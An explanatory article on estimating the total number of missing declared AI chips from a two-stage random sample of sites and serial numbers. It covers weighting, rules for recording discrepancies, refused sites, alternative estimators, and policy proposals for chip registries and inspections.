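# Estimating the total number of unaccounted AI chips from a two-stage inspection sample

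## What a two-stage chip inspection is meant to estimate

A two-stage chip inspection checks a country's account of its AI chips by examining a small random sample of them. AI chips, or accelerators, are specialised processors used to train and run large AI models. Most of them sit in data centers, often thousands to a building. The country first submits a declaration listing its sites and the serial numbers of the chips at each one. The listed chips are the *declared stock*. Inspectors then visit a random sample of the sites, draw serial numbers at random from each site's list, and look for the chips with those numbers.

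A *missing chip* is a declared chip that is not at its declared site and whose absence has no verified explanation. Inspectors can count the missing chips in their sample directly, but the government that sent them wants to know how many are missing from the whole declared stock, including the sites that nobody visited. This total is the only quantity the inspection is meant to estimate.

The total number of unaccounted chips matters because missing chips may point to *diversion*, the deliberate removal of declared chips to an unauthorized place or user, and a few diverted chips are of little use for building a leading AI model. Training one took thousands or tens of thousands of chips, according to *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security. A country missing 40,000 chips therefore poses quite a different problem from one missing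 40. The total excludes chips that the state never declared, which require other methods.

### A country with a million chips

Suppose a country declares 1,000,000 chips at 150 sites. Ten sites are large, with 50,000 chips each; 40 are medium, with 10,000 each; and 100 are small, with 1,000 each. The large sites hold half of the stock and the small sites hold a tenth. Inspectors randomly select 5 large, 10 medium and 5 small sites, then check 200 randomly selected chips at each. In total, they visit 20 sites and check 4,000 chips, or 0.4% of the stock.

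If the inspectors had instead drawn 4,000 serial numbers straight from the national list, they would have picked about 200 chips at every large site, 40 at every medium site and 4 at a typical small one, and would have had to travel to about 148 of the 150 sites. Drawing sites first cuts the travel to 20 visits. However, chips at one site often go missing together (if somebody has emptied a building, all of its chips are gone), so inspectors can learn less from 200 chips at one site than from 200 scattered over the country.

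To scale up what they find, inspectors need to know how likely each chip was to enter the sample. For a chip at a large site to be sampled, inspectors must first draw its site, which has probability 5/10, or 1/2. They must then draw its serial number from the 50,000 on the site's list, which has probability 200/50,000, or 1/250. The chip's *inclusion probability*, the chance, fixed by the design before the draw, that it enters the sample, is therefore 1/2 × 1/250 = 1/500. The chip's *weight* is one divided by that probability, or 500, so each sampled chip from a large site represents 500 declared chips.

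The same two steps give the weights for the other sites:

| Site size | Sites drawn | Chips checked at each | Inclusion probability of a chip | Weight | Chips checked × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 of 10 | 200 of 50,000 | 1/2 × 1/250 = 1/500 | 500 | 1,000 × 500 = 500,000 |
| Medium | 10 of 40 | 200 of 10,000 | 1/4 × 1/50 = 1/200 | 200 | 2,000 × 200 = 400,000 |
| Small | 5 of 100 | 200 of 1,000 | 1/20 × 1/5 = 1/100 | 100 | 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 |

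The last column is a check on the arithmetic. The weights of the 4,000 sampled chips add up to the 1,000,000 chips that the country declared, and the weights within each size of site add up to the number declared for that size. A missing chip at a large site counts five times as much as one at a small site only because the inspectors sampled a smaller share of the chips at large sites.

### From findings to a number

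An *estimator* is a rule for calculating an estimate of the unknown total from the findings. The natural rule here, called the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, adds up the weights of the sampled chips found missing. One missing chip at a large site (weight 500) and two at medium sites (weight 200 each) would give an estimate of 500 + 2 × 200 = 900 missing chips nationwide. The estimator is written T̂ = Σ wᵢyᵢ, where the sum runs over the sampled chips, wᵢ is the weight of chip i, and yᵢ is 1 if the chip is missing and 0 if it is present.

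An estimator's *bias* is the difference between its average over all possible samples and the true total. The weighted sum is unbiased if inspectors record every sampled chip correctly. A missing chip at a large site has a 1/500 chance of being sampled and adds 500 to the estimate if it is, so it adds exactly 1 on average. The same is true of missing chips with weights of 200 and 100.

A cruder rule that ignores site sizes can give the wrong total. Inspectors who checked 4,000 of 1,000,000 chips might count each missing chip they found as 250. If 1,000 chips were missing, all from large sites, the sample would contain two of them on average, and the average estimate would be 500. If all 1,000 were missing from small sites, the sample would contain ten on average, and the average estimate would be 2,500.

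An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in every inspection. Suppose someone has removed all 50,000 chips from one large site and none from the other 149. With probability 1/2, the inspectors select that site, find all 200 checked chips missing, and estimate that 200 × 500 = 100,000 chips are missing in total. Otherwise, they estimate zero. The average of the two estimates is the true total, 50,000, but each estimate is off by 50,000.

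The *standard error* is the inspectors' own estimate, calculated from their findings, of this typical distance between estimate and truth. If the thief had instead taken 5,000 chips from each of the ten large sites, the total loss would be the same, but the typical distance would shrink from 50,000 to about 4,700. The standard error can be misleading when the loss is all at one site. In the half of the draws that miss the emptied site, there is no variation among the checked chips, so inspectors using the usual formula would report zero missing chips with a standard error of zero.

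Inspectors therefore need an *upper confidence bound*, a limit computed by a method whose results fall below the true total in at most a stated share of repeated draws, such as 5%. If they report a 95% upper bound of 60,000 missing chips, the 95% means that their method would give too low a bound in at most 5% of draws. It is not the probability that this country has lost fewer than 60,000 chips. A method that always reported the country's full declared total of 1,000,000 chips would also satisfy the definition, since no more than that can be missing. The difficulty is finding a method that gives smaller bounds and is still too low in at most 5% of draws.

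### Why the probabilities should come from the draw

The derivation of the weights required no assumptions about where the missing chips were or why they were missing. This is characteristic of *design-based inference*, which takes its probabilities only from the random draw and treats the locations of the missing chips as fixed but unknown.

The main alternative is to assume a model of how chips go missing, for instance that each chip in the country has the same small chance of disappearing, independently of the others. That might be an adequate approximation for hardware failures. It seems a poor one for diversion, because the people who remove the chips choose which sites to take them from, and they can take the inspectors' assumption into account. Inspectors who assumed a uniform rate might visit 20 small sites for convenience, find all 4,000 checked chips in place, and conclude that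 almost no chips were missing nationally. But a state that had noticed the inspectors' preference for small sites would take its chips from the large ones.

The inspectors do not know where chips were removed, but they control the random draw, and the state does not know its outcome. The state may know the design, including that a large site has a one-in-two chance of a visit and a small site one in twenty. It can then arrange the removals to make the estimate as erratic as possible, for example by emptying a single building, but the weighted sum will still be right on average.

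This protection works only if the state commits to its list before the draw and has no time to move chips afterwards. If it learns on Monday which five large sites the inspectors will visit on Friday, it can truck chips over from the other five, and the 1/2 in the calculation is no longer valid. Proposals for chip inspection address this with short deadlines. CNAS would have owners mail selected chips to a government office within a period too short to bring them in from another country. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest 24 to 48 hours for such requests.

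Every declared chip must also have some chance of selection, and the inspectors must know that chance. A site that the inspectors have agreed never to enter has an inclusion probability of zero, and weighting the other sites cannot correct for its omission.

### Who has proposed random chip inspections

The proposals are meant either to enforce American export controls or to verify international agreements on AI. For enforcing export controls, the inspector would usually be the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers them for goods with both civilian and military uses, or an auditor working under it.

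The 2023 CNAS paper recommended that BIS pilot a registry of exported AI chips and draw random serial numbers from it every two weeks. Staff would match each mailed-in chip to its number, look for signs of tampering and send it back within a day or two. Because the chips are mailed to the inspector, BIS would not need to sample sites first, so this is a one-stage sample. It was meant to rule out large-scale smuggling, of 10,000 chips or more in six months. CNAS calculated that checking one chip in 2,000 each year would be enough to do this.

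One refinement in the paper, checking risky buyers more often than trusted ones, does not harm the estimate because the weights can allow for it. Another, exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips, would mean those chips are never sampled, so no weighting could account for them.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, has come closer to a two-stage design. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes that importers hire private auditors accredited by BIS. An auditor would visit a data center, compare the number of servers with the expected number, and pick a few at random for closer inspection. Sites with more chips would be visited more often, and Grunewald puts the rate at about 70 inspections a month per million chips. The 2026 IAPS paper by Avellar and Grunewald describes on-site checks of a random sample of serial numbers,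 as well as random requests to return chips. It would reserve site visits mainly for high-risk exports to limit costs, but if inspectors choose sites based on suspicion, their findings cannot be generalized to the sites they don't visit.

The second family concerns treaties between states that distrust one another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. It would begin with unique chip identities and a registry, then add random audits along the supply chain, from factories to data centers. The closest match to the invented country is the low-technology option in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Under this option, countries report where their AI data centers are, count the chips in them and keep a registry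 up to date. Inspectors then check that a random sample of the expected chips is present.

Other treaty proposals would create a list of chips from which inspectors could draw a sample. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft text. Its fifth article requires each party to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by location, type, quantity and, where available, serial number, and to renew the register at least every 90 days. Broken chips stay on the register until officials certify their destruction, so a party could not explain a missing chip just by claiming that it had broken. The article provides for on-site inspections and inventory checks but does not require a random draw.

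Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, draw on a database of 33 arms-control treaties and would rely first on continuous remote monitoring. Inspectors would follow up anomalies and requests from states, and would routinely visit the most important facilities. Visits prompted by an anomaly may well catch more cheating per trip than random visits, but sites chosen this way have no known inclusion probability, so the findings should be reported alongside the weighted estimate and not included in it.

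Most of these proposals are designed to detect whether chips are being diverted. Those that include calculations, such as CNAS's and Grunewald's, give the probability of catching diversion. Estimating how many chips are missing is a further step, though it can use the same visits.

### Whether any such inspection exists

As of early December 2026, no public evidence has emerged that any country keeps a national registry of AI chips or draws random inspections from one. Published sources mostly cover the United States, so a scheme elsewhere could have gone unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking in 2024, and Avellar and Grunewald still treat a registry as something that BIS could create. BIS's existing records show cumulative shipments, not how many chips are in a given building today. Data-center operators that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users" are a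 partial exception, because they must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

BIS does check on buyers abroad, but Grunewald says it makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all the goods it controls, and thinks very few of them are routine checks on AI chips.

New legislation may change this, though perhaps not by much. The Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. In early December, the journalist Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had cleared it for the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass. The act would accept facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

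In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that the "periodic on-site audits or inventories" in the committee text need not be random or come at short notice, so operators could move incriminating items before the auditors arrive. The objection looks sound for estimation as well as for deterrence, since a predictable date gives a state time to fill gaps in its inventory. Under the committee text, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported chips, and it could choose one that involves no inspections.

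## Recording sampled chips as present, missing or unresolved

Each sampled chip at a large site has a weight of 500, so recording one as missing adds 500 chips to the national estimate. When an inspector cannot find a chip, accepting a false excuse lowers the estimate by 500, and rejecting a true one raises it by 500. Inspectors and the state should therefore agree on the recording rules before the sample is drawn, when neither knows which side a given rule will favor.

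The rules need a cut-off time, say noon on the day before the draw. The state freezes its list at that moment, and inspectors judge every sampled chip by where it was then. Otherwise, an operator who heard that inspectors were looking for a certain serial number could record a fake transfer for it the same day. Avellar and Grunewald propose that companies upload their inventory list, rack map and shipping logs before an inspection, which would also stop operators from writing the paperwork afterwards.

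Inspectors enter 0 for a chip that is at its site or whose absence they have verified to be innocent, and 1 for a missing chip. If they cannot yet check an explanation, they mark the chip as *unresolved* and give the operator a deadline, such as 14 days, to supply proof. If the operator doesn't supply it in time, they count the chip as missing. Similarly, the Australian standard-setter AUASB requires auditors of company accounts to treat an item as misstated if they can apply neither the planned test nor a suitable alternative. Inspectors can still publish two estimates, one counting unresolved chips as missing and the other counting them as present. With three unresolved chips at medium sites, where each sampled chip represents 200 chips, the estimates would differ by 3 × 200 = 600.

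### Six kinds of discrepancy

| What inspectors find | Evidence that would justify a 0 |
|---|---|
| The chip is absent and nobody can say why | The chip turns up elsewhere at the site within a fixed search time |
| A chip with another serial number is in its place | The manufacturer's records show a typing error in the list, or the operator proves where the listed chip went |
| The operator says the chip is away for repair | The repairer confirms the serial number and shows the chip, or proves what became of it |
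| The chip is in transit between sites | The carrier's record predates the cut-off, and inspectors see the chip on arrival |
| The operator says it scrapped the chip | An official or accredited auditor certified the destruction of that serial number |
| Inspectors cannot reach the chip | The operator gives access within a fixed time, with the server under seal until then |

If inspectors do not get this evidence by the deadline, they enter 1. They should also search equally hard at every site. If they spend a day looking for an absent chip at one site and ten minutes at another, the difference in effort will show up in the estimate as a difference in missing chips.

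Chips that the operator has reported lost should stay on the state's list until someone verifies what happened to them. The registry that CNAS proposed would require owners to report chips they had resold, destroyed or lost. If the state could remove "lost" chips from its list before the cut-off, inspectors would never sample them, and the inspection would miss the unexplained losses it is meant to count.

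### How many chips go missing innocently

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that operators replace about 0.45% of chips a year because they break. The figure comes from *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), a study of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 448 of Nvidia's A100 chips and 608 of its newer H100s. Delta's operators replaced four A100s in 895 days because they would not start up, and two H100s in 146 days because of memory faults. That is six replacements in about 1,340 chip-years (11.7 million chip-hours), or about 0.45% a year.

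At this rate, operators in the invented country replace about 4,500 of their 1,000,000 chips a year. If the declaration is a year out of date, inspectors should expect about 18 of the 4,000 serial numbers in their sample to belong to chips that operators have since replaced. If they recorded all 18 as missing, the weighted estimate would be about 4,500 missing chips, even if the country had diverted none. If operators updated the declaration every 90 days, the sample would include at most about four replaced chips on average, or fewer than one if they updated it every two weeks.

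Six replacements are too few to estimate the yearly rate precisely. If they were independent of each other, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16% to 0.97%, or 7 to 39 replaced chips in a sample checked against a year-old list. The rate was higher for H100s (0.8%) than for A100s (0.4%), but the H100 figure is based on only two replacements. Delta is a university machine whose chips were busy about half the time or less, and chips in a more heavily used commercial cluster may wear out faster.

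New sites may also see more replacements, since the six exclude any made during Delta's testing period. In an earlier version of the study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) found serious memory errors in six of 848 chips, mostly during testing, and thought the operators had probably replaced those chips.

In 2023, CNAS guessed a much higher figure of about 5% a year, with 0.67% as its most optimistic case. At 5%, 200 chips in the sample would be missing for innocent reasons. But CNAS was estimating failures, and a chip can fail without being removed from the site. Delta's A100s logged 14,821 critical errors, yet the operators replaced only four of the chips. The lower figure therefore seems the better guide to how many serial numbers will be missing from a site, at least until someone publishes data from a large commercial data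 center.

Each repair claim needs its own proof, preferably from the manufacturer or someone else outside the operator's control. If inspectors instead subtracted the expected 18 replacements from the number of absent chips and weighted the remainder, the state could divert up to about 4,500 chips a year without raising the estimate. For example, if operators had replaced only five of the sampled chips and the state had diverted another 13, inspectors would subtract all 18 and estimate that nothing was missing. Inspectors can use the replacement rate to decide how many repair claims to prepare for and to notice when a state makes far too many.

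Broken chips that are still in their racks count as present. Inspectors only need to know whether a chip is there, whereas a company stocktake also bears on what the stock is worth, including whether it has deteriorated, according to Chartered Accountants Ireland. Delta's servers were available 99.3% to 99.4% of the time. If the invented country's servers were similar, between 24 and 28 of the 4,000 sampled chips would be in a server that was down at any moment. Inspectors who counted only working chips would record more chips as missing because of this downtime than because of a whole year of replacements.

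Operators may also have a fair reason to ask for time before opening a working server. Cui and colleagues found that on Delta, letting running jobs finish and restarting a server could take up to 48 hours. Inspectors could seal the server and allow up to 48 hours before it is opened, which would give operators this time without letting anyone fill an empty slot.

### Checking the list against the floor, and the floor against the list

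So far, inspectors have started with a serial number on the list and looked for the chip. They could also pick a chip from a rack and look for its number on the list. Auditors checking a company's stock do both. In McGraw Hill's *Willis & Adams International*, a textbook case about an inventory audit, the auditor traces some items from the warehouse to the inventory report to test whether the report is complete (a "floor to sheet" test). The auditor traces other items from the report to the tags made during the count, to test whether the listed stock exists. An older British and Irish standard, FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 501 Audit evidence*, also describes test counts in both directions.

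An inspector can identify a missing chip only by drawing its serial number from the list and looking for it, since a check that starts with chips on the floor cannot select one that is gone. Checking from the list cannot find chips that the state left off it. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, likewise says that an auditor who samples recorded items will not discover omitted ones. The weighted estimate of missing chips should therefore use only the serial numbers drawn from the list.

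Checking the chips on the floor against the site's list is still worth an hour of the visit. A chip whose number is not on the list may be an unregistered replacement, which would support the operator's account of a broken chip. It may also belong to another site, which would suggest that somebody moved it to take the place of a missing one.

Some operators will have too few chips at one site and too many at another, and will suggest offsetting the shortage with the surplus. Suppose a medium site lacks 300 of its listed chips, and a second has 300 chips that are not on its list. The *net* discrepancy is zero, but the *gross* shortage is 300. If the serial numbers of the extra chips match those of the absent ones, inspectors have found the chips, and can enter 0 for any of them in the sample once they have verified the move. If the serial numbers do not match, 300 declared chips are missing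 and the state also has 300 undeclared chips. Offsetting the two would let a state divert its newest chips and replace them with older ones from a warehouse.

If an operator has removed 200 of the 10,000 listed chips at a medium site and replaced them with 200 others, a count will still come to 10,000 and won't reveal the swap. Inspectors who check 200 serial numbers drawn at random from the list will find four missing on average. Each sampled chip represents 50 listed chips at the site, and the site represents four medium sites, so each missing chip has a weight of 200 and the four together add 800 to the national estimate.

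### Which findings carry a weight

A finding can represent chips elsewhere only if it came from the random sample. Suppose inspectors follow an informant's tip to a small site and find 300 of its 1,000 chips missing. The estimate counts this loss once, as 300 chips. Losses at randomly sampled small sites are multiplied by 20 because each of those sites represents 20 sites, but doing the same here would give 6,000 missing chips on the evidence of one tip.

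If the tip arrives before the draw, inspectors can take the site off the sampling list, count its loss of 300 chips separately and draw five of the other 99 small sites. The weight of a chip at those sites falls from 100 to 99/5 × 5 = 99, and inspectors add the 300 to the weighted estimate. The PCAOB has auditors do much the same with items they have chosen to examine in full. If the tip arrives after the draw, the estimate already covers the named site on average, so adding 300 would count its loss twice. Inspectors should instead report the 300 beside the estimate as a confirmed loss.

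Operators may argue that a missing chip from the random sample should count only once too, because it resulted from a one-off event, such as a theft by one employee. AUASB lets auditors call a finding an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has made them highly certain that it is unrepresentative. Chip inspectors should be stricter still and never remove the chip's weight. The weight already accounts for the small chance that a one-off theft enters the sample. If inspectors added only 1 for each such chip they found, their estimate would leave out almost all the chips lost to one-off thefts across the country.

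Inspectors will underestimate losses on average if they replace a randomly drawn site's sample estimate with a full count only when the sample includes a missing chip. They will naturally want to do this, because a full count seems better than an estimate from 200 chips. Suppose a medium site has lost 30 of its 10,000 chips. A random sample of 200 has about a 46% chance of including at least one of the 30. If inspectors enter 30 when it does and zero when it doesn't, their average entry is about 14, less than half the true loss. The ordinary sample estimate, which counts 50 for each missing chip found, averages 30.

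The inspectors can correct for this by dividing the full count by the probability that a draw triggers one. They enter 30/0.455, or about 66, in the 46% of draws that trigger a count and zero in the rest, so the average across draws is 30 again. They then apply the site's weight of four as usual. The correction hardly matters for a site that has lost 500 chips or more, because fewer than one draw in 20,000 would miss them all.

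Inspectors can calculate the probability of a full count only if they set the rule for it beforehand, for example "count the whole site if any sampled chip is missing at the deadline". If they decide on the day, perhaps because an operator complains that the estimate looks too high, they should keep the sample estimate in the national total and report the full count separately. A simpler rule would be to choose a few of the sampled sites at random for full counts before any visits begin, and enter the results without a correction.

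### When a site refuses entry

Suppose the inspectors visit ten medium sites, and the operator of one refuses to let them in. At the other nine, they check 1,800 chips and find nine missing. These nine chips contribute 9 × 200 = 1,800 to the national estimate of missing chips.

One option is to drop the refused site and use the other nine to represent all 40. Each chip's weight rises from 200 to about 222, and the medium sites' contribution becomes 2,000. Another is to impute one missing chip among the refused site's 200, the average for the other nine sites, which also gives 10 × 200 = 2,000. Both methods assume that a site that refuses inspectors is no worse than one that admits them.

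That assumption might hold if a flood had closed the building, but it is a bad one if the operator could choose whether to admit the inspectors. If the operator had emptied the site, letting them in would add 200 × 200 = 40,000 to the estimate, while refusing would add only 200. Drawing a substitute site has the same fault, because the state could keep refusing until the inspectors drew a site it was willing to show them.

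Counting the refused site as wholly missing removes this incentive. All 200 sampled chips are recorded as missing and add 40,000 to the estimate, the same as if inspectors had found the building empty, so the medium sites contribute 41,800 in total. A refusal at a large site would add 100,000 and one at a small site would add 20,000. If the operator locks only one hall, the rule applies only to the sampled chips inside it, so 40 such chips at a medium site would add 8,000.

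This rule may greatly overstate the loss when the refusal is innocent. Inspectors should therefore report both 41,800 and 1,800, the figure that would apply if the refused site were complete, and explain that the gap comes from one site's refusal. They should also try to narrow the gap. The PCAOB lets auditors leave an item unexamined if counting it as misstated would not change their conclusion. Otherwise, auditors should consider other ways to get the evidence and whether the reason they could not examine the item raises the risk of fraud.

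If a government were worried about losses of 10,000 chips or more, inspectors would not need to do much about one unreachable small-site chip that represents 100 chips in the estimate, but they would clearly need to follow up on the medium site that refused them entry. A second visit could settle whether that site's chips were present if inspectors had watched the entrances since the refusal. Otherwise, the operator might have brought chips in during the delay, and finding the building full a week later would not show that it was full at the cut-off.

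## Scaling the findings up to a national total

After inspectors record every sampled chip as 0 or 1, they can estimate the national total by adding up the weights of the missing chips. Suppose they check 200 chips at each of 20 sites in the invented country. At 17 sites, all the checked chips are present. At the other three, 2 chips are missing from a large site, 5 from a medium site, and 40 from a small site.

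Inspectors first scale each finding up to its site. The large site lists 50,000 chips, so each of the 200 checked chips represents 250. Two missing chips therefore suggest that 500 are missing from the site. Inspectors then scale the site up to its size class. They visited half of the large sites, so this one represents two and adds 1,000 missing chips to the national estimate.

| Site | Missing among 200 checked | Estimated missing at the site | Sites it represents | Added to the national estimate |
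|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2 | 2 × 250 = 500 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Medium | 5 | 5 × 50 = 250 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Small | 40 | 40 × 5 = 200 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Total | 47 | | | 6,000 |

The two-stage Horvitz-Thompson estimator is T̂ = Σ t̂ᵢ/πᵢ, where the sum runs over the visited sites, t̂ᵢ is the estimated number of chips missing at site i, and πᵢ is the site's inclusion probability (1/2, 1/4 or 1/20). The course notes *Cluster Sampling* describe it as a Horvitz-Thompson estimator made out of smaller ones, because each t̂ᵢ is itself a weighted sum. Adding up the chip weights gives the same answer, 2 × 500 + 5 × 200 + 40 × 100 = 6,000.

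If inspectors ignored the weights and counted each missing chip as 250, they would estimate 47 × 250 = 11,750 missing chips. This is nearly double the weighted estimate because small sites hold a tenth of the country's chips but supplied a quarter of the sample and 40 of the 47 missing chips.

### Why the weighted sum is unbiased

The proof takes a few lines. Number the declared chips from 1 to 1,000,000, and let yₖ be 1 if chip k is missing and 0 if it is present. Let Iₖ be 1 if the draw selects chip k and 0 if it does not, and let πₖ be the chip's inclusion probability. Chips outside the sample add nothing, so the estimate can be written as a sum over every chip in the country:

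T̂ = Σ Iₖyₖ/πₖ

Only the Iₖ change from one draw to the next. Each is 1 with probability πₖ, so its average over all possible draws is πₖ. Writing E for that average and T for the true number of missing chips,

E(T̂) = Σ πₖyₖ/πₖ = Σ yₖ = T.

The two stages affect the proof only through πₖ. Chips at the same site tend to enter the sample together, but the proof still holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when its terms are related. Sampling chips together does, however, greatly affect how far a single estimate can fall from the true total.

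The estimator is named after Horvitz and Thompson, who published *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* in 1952. They wanted to handle samples in which some units are more likely to be selected than others and no unit can be selected twice. They acknowledged that the two selection schemes they discussed had limited application, but expected them to be useful for the first stage of multi-stage designs, which in a chip inspection is the selection of sites.

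### Basu's elephants

The best-known objection to the estimator is a joke in Basu's *The Circus Example* (1971). A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of his 50 elephants but is willing to weigh only one. He plans to weigh Sambo, who was of average weight three years ago, and multiply the result by 50. The circus statistician objects that the choice isn't random, so the two agree on a draw that gives Sambo a 99/100 chance of selection and each of the other 49 a 1/4,900 chance.

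The draw selects Sambo. The owner wants to multiply Sambo's weight by 50 as before, but the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is Sambo's weight times 100/99, barely more than the weight of one elephant. If the draw had selected the big elephant Jumbo, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

Suppose every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, so the herd weighs 200 tonnes. The estimate is then about 4 tonnes in 99% of draws and 19,600 tonnes in the other 1%. The average is 0.99 × 4.04 + 0.01 × 19,600 = 200 tonnes, which is the correct total, but no single draw gives an estimate close to it.

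The problem comes from the draw, in which the 49 elephants that made up 98% of the weight had a combined chance of only 1% of being selected. Penn State's online statistics lesson *Unequal Probability Sampling* explains that weighted estimates vary little when each unit's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its value. Sambo, however, was 4,851 times as likely to be selected as another elephant of the same weight.

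*Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) reports that the statistician Hájek replied to Basu with a different estimator. It uses a second quantity that is known for every unit and roughly proportional to the one being estimated. Here that quantity is each elephant's weight three years ago, which the owner knows. If the herd weighed 180 tonnes then and Sambo has since grown from 3.6 to 4 tonnes, the estimate is 180 × 4/3.6 = 200 tonnes. The selection probabilities cancel out because the sample contains only one elephant. Drawing Jumbo would also give a sensible answer, provided he had grown at about the same rate as the others.

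Hájek's reply works for elephants because an elephant's old weight is a good guide to its present weight. It is less help to chip inspectors. The number of chips declared at a site limits how many can be missing there, but it is a poor guide to the actual number, because whoever diverts the chips chooses where to take them from.

The estimate of 6,000 is a mild example of the circus problem. One small site accounts for 4,000 of it, although that site holds only 1,000 chips and is probably missing about 200. The right figure for small sites is 4,000 if 20 of the 100 have each lost 200 chips, but only 200 if this is the only one with losses. Inspectors sampling five small sites would find exactly one with losses 42% of the time in the first case and 5% of the time in the second. The finding therefore favors widespread losses, but not strongly enough to rule out losses at a single site.

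The uncertainty about the national total comes mainly from the 95 small sites that inspectors did not visit. Most of it would remain even if they counted all 1,000 chips at the small site, where they might learn that 190 or 210 are missing rather than 200.

Another way to limit extreme estimates is to change the small probabilities in the formula. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* raises those below a threshold, which adds some bias but lowers the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth). If chip inspectors treated each small site's chance of selection as 1/10 when it was actually 1/20, they would cut the 4,000 to 2,000 and the national estimate to 4,000. This seems unwise when the state can read the rules, because it could take all its chips from small sites, and the estimate would then miss half of them on average.

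### Using the size of each site

Hájek's estimator is a *ratio estimator*. For chips, inspectors would divide the weighted number of missing chips by the weighted number of declared chips at the visited sites, then multiply by the declared stock. In the invented country, this doesn't change the estimate, because every site in a size class is the same size and the weights always add up to 1,000,000.

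Real sites would vary in size. Suppose medium sites average 10,000 chips, but the ten that inspectors draw average 12,000. Scaling these ten up to all 40 medium sites gives 480,000 chips, when medium sites actually hold 400,000. If the ordinary weighted sum for medium sites came to 1,200 missing chips, the ratio estimator would reduce it to 1,200 × 400,000/480,000 = 1,000. The ratio estimator is slightly biased, but it varies less from draw to draw than the ordinary weighted sum if larger sites tend to lose more chips.

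Adjusting for size with a ratio estimator can make the estimate less precise if totals don't rise with size. *Cluster Sampling* estimates patients' out-of-pocket spending from three of a city's ten hospitals in one example. The standard error is about 12.5% of the estimate with the ordinary weighted sum and about 16% with the ratio estimator. Size was a poor guide to spending, since the hospital with the most patients did not have the highest total.

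Datta and Polson's results are more favorable to Hájek's estimator. In their main simulations, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator's mean squared error was between 1.6 and 4.3 times Hájek's. But their sample size varied by chance, one of the conditions under which Hájek's estimator does better. Chip inspectors fix their sample at 4,000 chips, so they should expect a smaller gain. For them, the ratio estimator is mainly worth using when sites within a class differ a lot in size, and they should choose it before drawing the sample.

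Inspectors can also use site sizes in the draw itself, by making a site's chance of a visit proportional to the number of chips it holds. With 20 visits, each of the ten large sites would have a chance of 20 × 50,000/1,000,000 = 1, so inspectors would visit all of them. A medium site's chance would be 1/5 and a small site's 1/50. If inspectors still checked 200 chips at each site, the two stages would balance out:

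- at a large site, 1 × 200/50,000 = 1/250
- at a medium site, 1/5 × 200/10,000 = 1/250
- at a small site, 1/50 × 200/1,000 = 1/250

Every chip would then have a weight of 250, so the crude calculation that gave 11,750 would be correct. But a missing chip at a small site would count as 250 missing chips instead of 100, so losses at small sites would make the estimate vary more. The design is better suited to a state that loses chips roughly in proportion to the size of its sites.

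The related *Hansen-Hurwitz estimator* applies when inspectors draw sites *with replacement*, so they can draw the same site more than once. It is T̂ = (1/n) Σ t̂ᵢ/pᵢ, where n is the number of draws and pᵢ is the site's chance of selection on each draw. Each draw gives an estimate of the total, and the estimator averages these, counting a site twice if inspectors draw it twice. For the large sites, pᵢ is 1/10, so the site with an estimated 500 missing chips gives 5,000 and the other four give zero. The average is 1,000, as before.

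Penn State compares the two estimators on three farms that produce 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, using two draws with selection chances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Both estimators average 42, the true total, but the variance (the average squared distance from that total) is about 35 for Hansen-Hurwitz and 146 for Horvitz-Thompson. The selection chances were roughly proportional to the wheat each farm produced, which suits Hansen-Hurwitz. Chip inspectors have little reason to draw with replacement, because five such draws from ten large sites would repeat at least one site about 70% of the time. However, the simple variance formula for sampling with replacement is still a useful shortcut.

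### Variance between sites and within them

The estimate of 6,000 depends on which sites the inspectors happened to draw and on which chips they happened to draw there. Statisticians can separate these two kinds of luck using a general rule about variance:

Var(T̂) = Var[E(T̂ | sites)] + E[Var(T̂ | sites)]

The bar in E(T̂ | sites) means "with the drawn sites held fixed". If inspectors repeated only the draw of chips, each t̂ᵢ would average tᵢ, the true number missing at that site. E(T̂ | sites) is therefore Σ tᵢ/πᵢ, the estimate they would get by counting every chip at the sites they visited. It changes only when different sites are drawn, and its variance is the *between-site* part.

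For the other part, let Vᵢ be the variance of t̂ᵢ over repeated draws of chips at site i. Inspectors draw chips independently at each site, so for a fixed set of visited sites, the variance of the estimated total is Σ Vᵢ/πᵢ² over those sites. Each site enters this sum with probability πᵢ, which cancels one πᵢ in the denominator. The average over all possible samples of sites is therefore Σ Vᵢ/πᵢ over every site in the country, which is the *within-site* part.

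Suppose a size class has N sites, of which inspectors visit n, and they check m of the M chips at each. The variance for that class is

N²(1 − n/N)S²/n + (N/n) Σ Vᵢ, with Vᵢ = M²(1 − m/M)Sᵢ²/m.

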